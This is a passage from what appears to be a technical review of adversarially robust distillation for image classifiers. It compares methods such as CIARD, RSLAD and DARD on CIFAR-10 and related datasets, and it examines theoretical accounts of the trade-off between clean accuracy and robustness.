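| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 41.31 | 30.00 | 26.45 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.86 | 32.30 | 27.61 |

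At the two smaller budgets, the teacher improves all three measures by more than the variation between runs. At 8/255, only the gain in clean accuracy is clear. SortNet, a network whose design limits how quickly its output can change, has a higher certified accuracy at that budget (40.39%) and nearly the same clean accuracy (54.84%).

The last two columns show how a certificate limits the amount by which an attack can overestimate robust accuracy. At 8/255, the true robust accuracy of the CC-Dist students must be between 35.05% and 36.40% on average, so even a perfect attack could lower the AutoAttack figure by only 1.35 points. At 2/255, it could lower the figure by up to 6.19 points.

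This certainty requires giving up clean accuracy, which at 8/255 is more than 33 points lower for CC-Dist than for CIARD's ResNet-18. Verification can also take much longer than training. De Palma estimates that verifying a CC-Dist student on CIFAR-10 takes about 30 hours at 2/255, compared with 4.5 hours to train it, but only about 3 hours at 8/255.

De Palma then replaced the robust teacher with a clean one. These results are for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with one training run each.

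| Teacher | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (CC-IBP) | 79.51 | 63.50 |
| Clean | 81.48 | 62.52 |
| Robust | 81.55 | 64.60 |

Both teachers raised clean accuracy by about two points. The robust teacher also raised certified accuracy by 1.10 points, while the clean teacher lowered it by 0.98. The comparison is flawed because De Palma lists a smaller weight on the distillation loss for the clean teacher. But the 2.08-point difference in certified accuracy is large compared with the variation in the main experiment, where the 95% confidence interval for CC-Dist was ±0.24 points.

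The clean teacher did this harm while processing only clean images, so its errors on attacked images cannot be the cause. More likely, its features depend on small details of the image, and a student cannot reproduce those features while keeping its own nearly constant across the whole perturbation budget.

A stronger robust teacher did not help either. On Tiny-ImageNet, De Palma tried a larger ResNet-18 variant that was more accurate and more robust than the usual teacher, and the student's certified accuracy fell from 27.40% to 26.09%. This is weak evidence because the larger teacher had trained for only 30 epochs instead of 100, but it agrees with Lee and Chung's finding that a teacher's robustness poorly predicts how well it teaches.

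## Measuring how much accuracy is traded for robustness

The table below shows how much clean accuracy different ResNet-18 networks give up on CIFAR-10 for robustness to AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. The last column, weighted robustness, is the plain average of clean and robust accuracy. CIARD's row comes from the supplement to *CIARD*, and the others come from the B-MTARD paper by Zhao, Wang and Wei. SCORE is a variant of TRADES.

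| Method | Teachers | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 94.57 | 0 | 47.29 |
| TRADES | None | 83.00 | 49.03 | 66.02 |
| SCORE | None | 84.43 | 49.25 | 66.84 |
| ARD | Robust | 84.11 | 48.20 | 66.16 |
| RSLAD | Robust | 83.99 | 50.98 | 67.49 |
| MTARD | Clean and robust | 87.36 | 46.18 | 66.77 |
| B-MTARD | Clean and robust | 88.20 | 47.44 | 67.82 |
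| CIARD | Clean and robust | 88.87 | 48.88 | 68.88 |

CIARD beats B-MTARD by 0.67 points of clean accuracy and 1.44 points of robust accuracy. Compared with RSLAD, it gains 4.88 points of clean accuracy but loses 2.10 points of robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 4.31 points below its clean teacher's 93.18%. The ordinarily trained ResNet-18 is a fairer reference than the teacher because it has the same architecture as the student. That network gets 5.4% of ordinary pictures wrong and CIARD's student gets 11.1% wrong, so robustness roughly doubles the number of errors on ordinary pictures.

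Some of CIARD's 1.44-point lead over B-MTARD could come from different training settings. Every baseline in CIARD's AutoAttack table exactly matches the earlier paper's figure, so CIARD probably reuses those results instead of retraining the networks. CIARD trained with batches of 64 images and a smoothly falling learning rate, while B-MTARD used batches of 128 and cut the learning rate sharply three times. Even for the same method, results have differed by up to 1.9 points between papers. On CIFAR-100, CIARD is again slightly more accurate on clean images (65.73% against 65.08%), but it is less robust under both PGD variants and under CW, where it scores 24.43% against B-MTARD's 25.45%.

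CIARD's AutoAttack table also leaves out TRADES, which uses no teacher and is 0.15 points more robust than CIARD. CIARD's benefit over adversarial training is therefore a useful gain of almost six points in clean accuracy, with no gain in robustness.

### The headline gains

The abstract of *CIARD* reports that robustness improves by an average of 3.53% across various attacks and clean accuracy by 5.87%, but it doesn't name a baseline. Both numbers exactly match the gaps between CIARD and TRADES in a single test, which attacks a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, and the results differ under stronger attacks.

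| Measure | CIARD minus TRADES (points) | CIARD minus B-MTARD (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | +5.87 | +0.67 |
| FGSM | +3.53 | +0.46 |
| PGD, Mądry variant | −0.65 | +0.02 |
| PGD, TRADES variant | +0.63 | +0.06 |
| CW | +0.38 | +0.73 |
| AutoAttack | −0.15 | +1.44 |

Across these five attacks, the average gain in robustness is 0.75 points over TRADES and 0.54 over B-MTARD. Adding the three black-box tests raises the average gain over TRADES to 2.0 points, mostly because of the Square attack with only 100 queries.

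FGSM results also hide the trade-off between accuracy and robustness when CIARD is compared with RSLAD. Under FGSM, CIARD scores 61.88% and RSLAD 60.41%, so CIARD seems both more accurate and more robust. But RSLAD scores higher under CW, AutoAttack and both versions of PGD.

### What equal weights assume

Weighted robustness is the accuracy a network would have if a fixed share of its inputs were clean and an attacker had altered the rest. With q for the clean share, C for clean accuracy and R for robust accuracy, it is

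$$A(q) = qC + (1-q)R$$

Zhao, Wang and Wei set q to 0.5, which treats the two accuracies as equally important. They chose each network's best checkpoint by this average, so it also affects the separate clean and robust figures.

Suppose one network is more accurate on clean images and another is more robust. The first has the higher A(q) once q exceeds

$$q^* = \frac{\text{robust loss}}{\text{robust loss} + \text{clean gain}}$$

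For CIARD against RSLAD, this is 2.10/(2.10 + 4.88), or about 30%.

| More accurate network | More robust network | Clean gain (points) | Robust loss (points) | Break-even clean share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTARD | RSLAD | 3.37 | 4.80 | 59% |
| B-MTARD | RSLAD | 4.21 | 3.54 | 46% |
| CIARD | RSLAD | 4.88 | 2.10 | 30% |
| Ordinary training | CIARD | 5.70 | 48.88 | 90% |

CIARD therefore beats RSLAD unless more than 70% of inputs are attacks. But by the same measure, a network with no defence beats CIARD when fewer than 10% are. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that practical systems mostly see natural inputs, as a self-driving car mostly sees ordinary street signs. They warn that designers might therefore give up on robustness.

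This calculation leaves out how harmful each mistake is. If 1% of inputs are attacks, CIARD is still the better choice when a mistake on an attacked input is more than about 12 times as harmful as an ordinary one. RSLAD becomes better than CIARD only when it is more than about 230 times as harmful. This is still a simplification, because an attacker can concentrate on the images that work and attack more often after succeeding.

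CIARD is not clearly the best method when clean and robust accuracy are weighted equally, either. A ResNet-18 student trained using AdaAD with IGDM reached 84.83% clean and 54.02% robust accuracy, an average of 69.43%. Its robust teacher was different from CIARD's, so the comparison is not controlled, but it shows that a single robust teacher can produce a higher average than CIARD's.

### Plotting a frontier

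A single pair of numbers can't show whether a method is better or has just chosen a different balance. For that, one needs a curve for each method:

1. Train several students with different loss weights, for example giving the clean teacher 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the total.
2. Repeat each setting with a few random seeds, and choose checkpoints on images outside the test set.
3. Plot clean accuracy on one axis and AutoAttack accuracy on the other.
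4. Remove every student that another student beats on both measures. The remaining points form the frontier.
5. Compare the methods' robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy.

Experiments by Yang and colleagues on CIFAR-10 give a small example. Here β is the weight of the TRADES penalty, and robust accuracy is measured under 10-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.031.

| Training | Clean (%) | PGD (%) |
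|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96 | 43.66 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55 | 46.63 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46 | 48.58 |
| TRADES, β = 3, with dropout | 86.43 | 49.01 |
| TRADES, β = 6, with dropout | 84.69 | 52.32 |

Without dropout, β = 3 gives higher clean and robust accuracy than β = 1, so the network with β = 1 is not on the frontier. Raising β from 3 to 6 moves along the frontier, trading 1.09 points of clean accuracy for 1.95 points of robust accuracy. Dropout improves both accuracies at both settings, which moves the whole frontier outward.

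A simple baseline for judging the trade is to choose at random, for each image, between the RSLAD student and the ordinarily trained ResNet-18. Using the ordinary network 46% of the time would match CIARD's clean accuracy of 88.87%, but robust accuracy would be only 27.5% against an attacker who knows which network will answer. CIARD's robust accuracy is 48.88%, so the two-teacher methods achieve a much better trade-off than random mixing.

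Nobody seems to have published a full frontier for CIARD. Clean accuracy varies by less than half a point across the sweep of its push weight, which is too little to draw a curve. A CIARD student with more weight on the robust teacher might match RSLAD's robustness and still be more accurate on clean images, which would make CIARD better outright. It might also have the same clean accuracy and robustness as RSLAD.

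### A task where the trade-off is unavoidable

A better method can only help so much if accuracy and robustness conflict in the task itself. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which they do. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1. Its first feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is only weakly related to the label:

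$$x_i = \eta y + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{noise} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. The sign of one weak feature is right about 51% of the time. The average of all the weak features is centered on 0.03y with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move that center to −0.03y, and a classifier that uses the average is then almost always wrong. The attacker can't flip the first feature, because that would take a change of 2, so a classifier that uses only that feature scores 95% with or without an attack.

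Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can do much better on both clean and robust accuracy. With these numbers, a classifier's robust accuracy is at most 19 times its error rate on clean inputs. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy therefore has at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19%.

The factor of 19 comes from two kinds of input that look identical. Suppose an input has label +1 and a correct first feature, and an attacker shifts its weak features. It then looks exactly like a clean input with label −1 and a wrong first feature. A classifier must give both the same answer, so it gets one wrong. The first kind makes up 95% of attacked inputs and the second makes up 5% of clean ones, so each point of clean accuracy gained this way lowers robust accuracy by 19 points. More training data would not help, because the inputs do not contain the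 information needed to tell the two kinds apart.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attacker does not produce proper adversarial examples. Its version of the task has a single weak feature with η = 3, which the attacker moves from 3 to −3. A value of −3 is about 66 million times as likely under the other label, so the attacker has arguably changed the right answer, as if it had replaced a picture of a cat with one of a dog. The model therefore applies to real images only if a change of 8/255 can remove genuine evidence about what a picture shows.

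### Features that are predictive but easy to alter

There is good evidence that it can, at least for the kind of evidence that networks use. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call a feature f useful if it correlates with the label. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

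A useful feature is non-robust if it fails the second condition for every positive γ. An example is the average of the weak features in the task of Tsipras and colleagues.

To show that such features exist in photographs, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that looks mislabelled. For example, they slightly altered a picture of a dog so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". A person would still see a dog. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

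| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy (%) | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, new label fixed for each original class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%. With random labels, the network could still learn a little from the visible features, which could explain a small part of the 63.3%. In the last row, every dog gets the same wrong label, so a network that learned the visible features would do worse than chance on the real test. The network trained on these labels still scored 43.7%, so the tiny alterations must contain patterns that help to classify real photographs.

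This explains why a robust student loses clean accuracy. Adversarial training discourages features that an attacker can reverse, and some of those features help on ordinary images. It also explains part of the conflict between the two teachers, because a clean teacher's outputs probably depend heavily on features that the robust teacher avoids.

But not every adversarial example works this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights, from examples that exploit patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such bugs. Removing these blind spots should not reduce clean accuracy, so the size of the unavoidable trade-off depends partly on how many adversarial examples are bugs.

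Ilyas and colleagues also describe a task with non-robust features in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, and adversarial training finds the perfect one. Non-robust features therefore explain why ordinary training produces fragile networks, but their presence does not mean that a robust network must be less accurate.

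### Are the classes far enough apart?

Yang and colleagues argue that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification. They measured the distance between images of different classes as the largest difference in any pixel value. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels are 0.212 apart, and the closest test and training images with different labels are 0.220 apart. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.031 could bring two images at most 0.062 closer together, which is too little to make images with different labels identical.

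If the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfect for perturbations up to r by measuring the distance from the input to every possible image of each class and returning the nearest class. If an attacker changes a picture of a cat by 0.031, the result is at most 0.031 from a cat and at least 0.181 from anything else, so the classifier still outputs "cat".

The theorem proves that such a classifier exists, but not that anyone could learn it. Building that classifier would require every possible picture of a cat. With only 50,000 training images, a classifier that gave each new picture the label of the nearest training image would often be wrong.

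The measured distances are also weak evidence. A distance of 0.212 means only that two images differ by that much in at least one of their 3,072 values. The classes in Tsipras and colleagues' task would also look separated by this measure, yet the trade-off is proven for that task. Among 50,000 samples with 10,000 weak features each, even the closest two would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, while the attacker can change each feature by only 0.06. Yang and colleagues reply that the task's classes are not separated, because the noise has no upper limit. That is correct for the full distribution, but measurements on a finite set of images cannot show whether real classes are separated in that stronger sense.

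Their experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. After adversarial training, a network correctly classified about 93% of attacked training images but only 43.5% of attacked test images. It had enough capacity to be robust on the training images but failed to generalise to new ones. Dropout narrowed that gap and, with TRADES, improved accuracy on both clean and attacked test images. Part of the trade-off on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from the training methods.

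### Too little data

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how a shortage of data could cause this tradeoff even when a perfect classifier exists. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues found, surprisingly, that extra training examples with correct labels can make a model worse.

Suppose the true rule multiplies three inputs by the weights (1, 0, 2) and adds the results. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with the correct output 2. Many sets of weights fit it, and the learner chooses the smallest, (0, 0, 2). Now add a second example, (1, 1, 0), with its correct output 1. The smallest weights that fit both are (0.5, 0.5, 2). The first weight has moved closer to the truth, but the second has moved away from it. If the second input is typically large and the first small, the model now makes bigger errors on new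 data. (The exact condition is that the second input's average square is more than three times the first's.)

Adversarial training also adds altered examples with correct labels, and could do similar harm. Enough examples remove the problem, because only the correct weights fit them all. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as they used more of the training set. On handwritten digits, however, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few examples and reduced it when there were many.

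The proposed remedy, robust self-training, resembles two-teacher distillation, with an ordinary network acting as the clean teacher. The ordinary network labels extra unlabelled images, and the robust network learns to match those labels. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this eliminates the trade-off for linear regression without noise. On CIFAR-10, it improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every training set size, with the largest gains when labelled data was scarce.

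The unlabelled images may be the important ingredient. Yang and colleagues tried robust self-training with only labelled data. On CIFAR-10, TRADES with β = 3 beat it on both clean accuracy and robustness at every setting they tested. On Restricted ImageNet, the labelled-only version was less robust than TRADES with β = 3 but slightly more accurate on clean images. CIARD and its predecessors mostly give the clean teacher the same labelled images the student could learn from anyway. The two terms that pull the student towards its teachers need no labels, so a trainer could apply them to a much larger set of images. CIARD's push loss, however, needs labels to find the clean teacher's mistakes.

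### Scale and the limit set by people

More data and computation improve robustness, but apparently they are not enough on their own. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) fitted formulas that predict robustness from a network's size, its training data and the quality of synthetic images. The formulas imply that, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or around 3,000 years on 25,000 H100-class GPUs.

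In a small study, people agreed with the original label for only about 90% of images altered by AutoAttack, and found that it no longer fitted the rest. This is a problem for the argument from well-separated classes, because an altered image of a cat can be far from every recorded picture of a dog and still no longer look like a cat. Keeping the original label for such images is arguably a mistake, so a robust accuracy of 100% at 8/255 is not a sensible target.

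This limit is too high to explain the results of small students, since CIARD's ResNet-18 is about 41 points below it. Much larger networks also lose less clean accuracy when trained for robustness. The strongest of the 15 RobustBench networks that Lee and Chung compared in 2026, a WideResNet-94-16, has 93.68% clean accuracy, only a point or two below what ordinary training usually achieves, and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. CIARD's student is 4.8 points less accurate on clean images than this network and 24.8 points less robust.

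Most of the clean accuracy that small students lose is therefore due to the limits of a small network, a small training set and current methods, rather than to CIFAR-10 itself. Distillation cannot simply transfer the larger network's advantage to a student, because that same WideResNet-94-16 was a poor teacher.

### Claims to have removed the trade-off

Some papers report that they have eliminated or nearly eliminated the trade-off. *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (Levi and Kontorovich, 2023) reports 95.01% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a method called DBAT, which doubles the number of classes so that the network learns "cat" and "attacked cat" separately. The network classifies an image as a cat if either of these is the most probable class. The idea is that two simple boundaries are easier to learn than one complicated boundary around both clean and attacked cats.

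Levi and Kontorovich designed DBAT to gain significant robustness with very little loss of clean accuracy, not to match the most robust networks. It should therefore be compared with other methods at the high-accuracy end of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The attack used to test it should target the combined ten-class answer. An attack that only lowers the probability of "cat" may raise "attacked cat" instead, which leaves the answer unchanged and makes the network look more robust than it is.

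Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *DARD*, listing "eliminating the robustness-accuracy trade-off inherent in standard adversarial training" among their contributions. Their method, Dice Adversarial Robustness Distillation, uses one adversarially trained teacher. The method averages the teacher's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of an image and trains the student to match that average on the attacked version. A variant, TDARD, also trains the student on clean images. The table gives clean and AutoAttack accuracy from the researchers' own tests of a ResNet-18.

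| Method | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.49 / 0 | 75.01 / 0 |
| Adversarial training | 81.33 / 46.63 | 58.59 / 20.85 |
| ARD | 84.01 / 45.78 | 59.50 / 21.54 |
| DARD | 83.56 / 47.75 | 61.13 / 23.44 |
| TDARD | 85.88 / 42.58 | 65.06 / 19.60 |

DARD has higher clean and robust accuracy than plain adversarial training on both datasets. But it is 9.9 points less accurate than ordinary training on clean CIFAR-10 images and 13.9 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-100 images, so the trade-off remains. It also appears between the two DARD variants on CIFAR-10, where adding clean images to the training raises clean accuracy by 2.3 points and lowers robust accuracy by 5.2.

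How robust the methods appear again depends on the attack. Under ordinary 20-step PGD, DARD scores 52.63% and TDARD 44.35%. Under a targeted version of PGD, they score 81.11% and 82.55%, which on their own would suggest almost no weakness.

Zou and colleagues' teacher may have been smaller than their student, although they present DARD as a way to transfer robustness from large networks to small ones. The teacher was a ResNet-56, which in its usual CIFAR-10 form has fewer than a million parameters, while the ResNet-18 student has about 11 million. RSLAD, published four years earlier, scores higher than DARD on both measures in Zhao, Wang and Wei's CIFAR-10 tests. But RSLAD's teacher was a much larger WideResNet-34-10, so the comparison does not show which training method is better.
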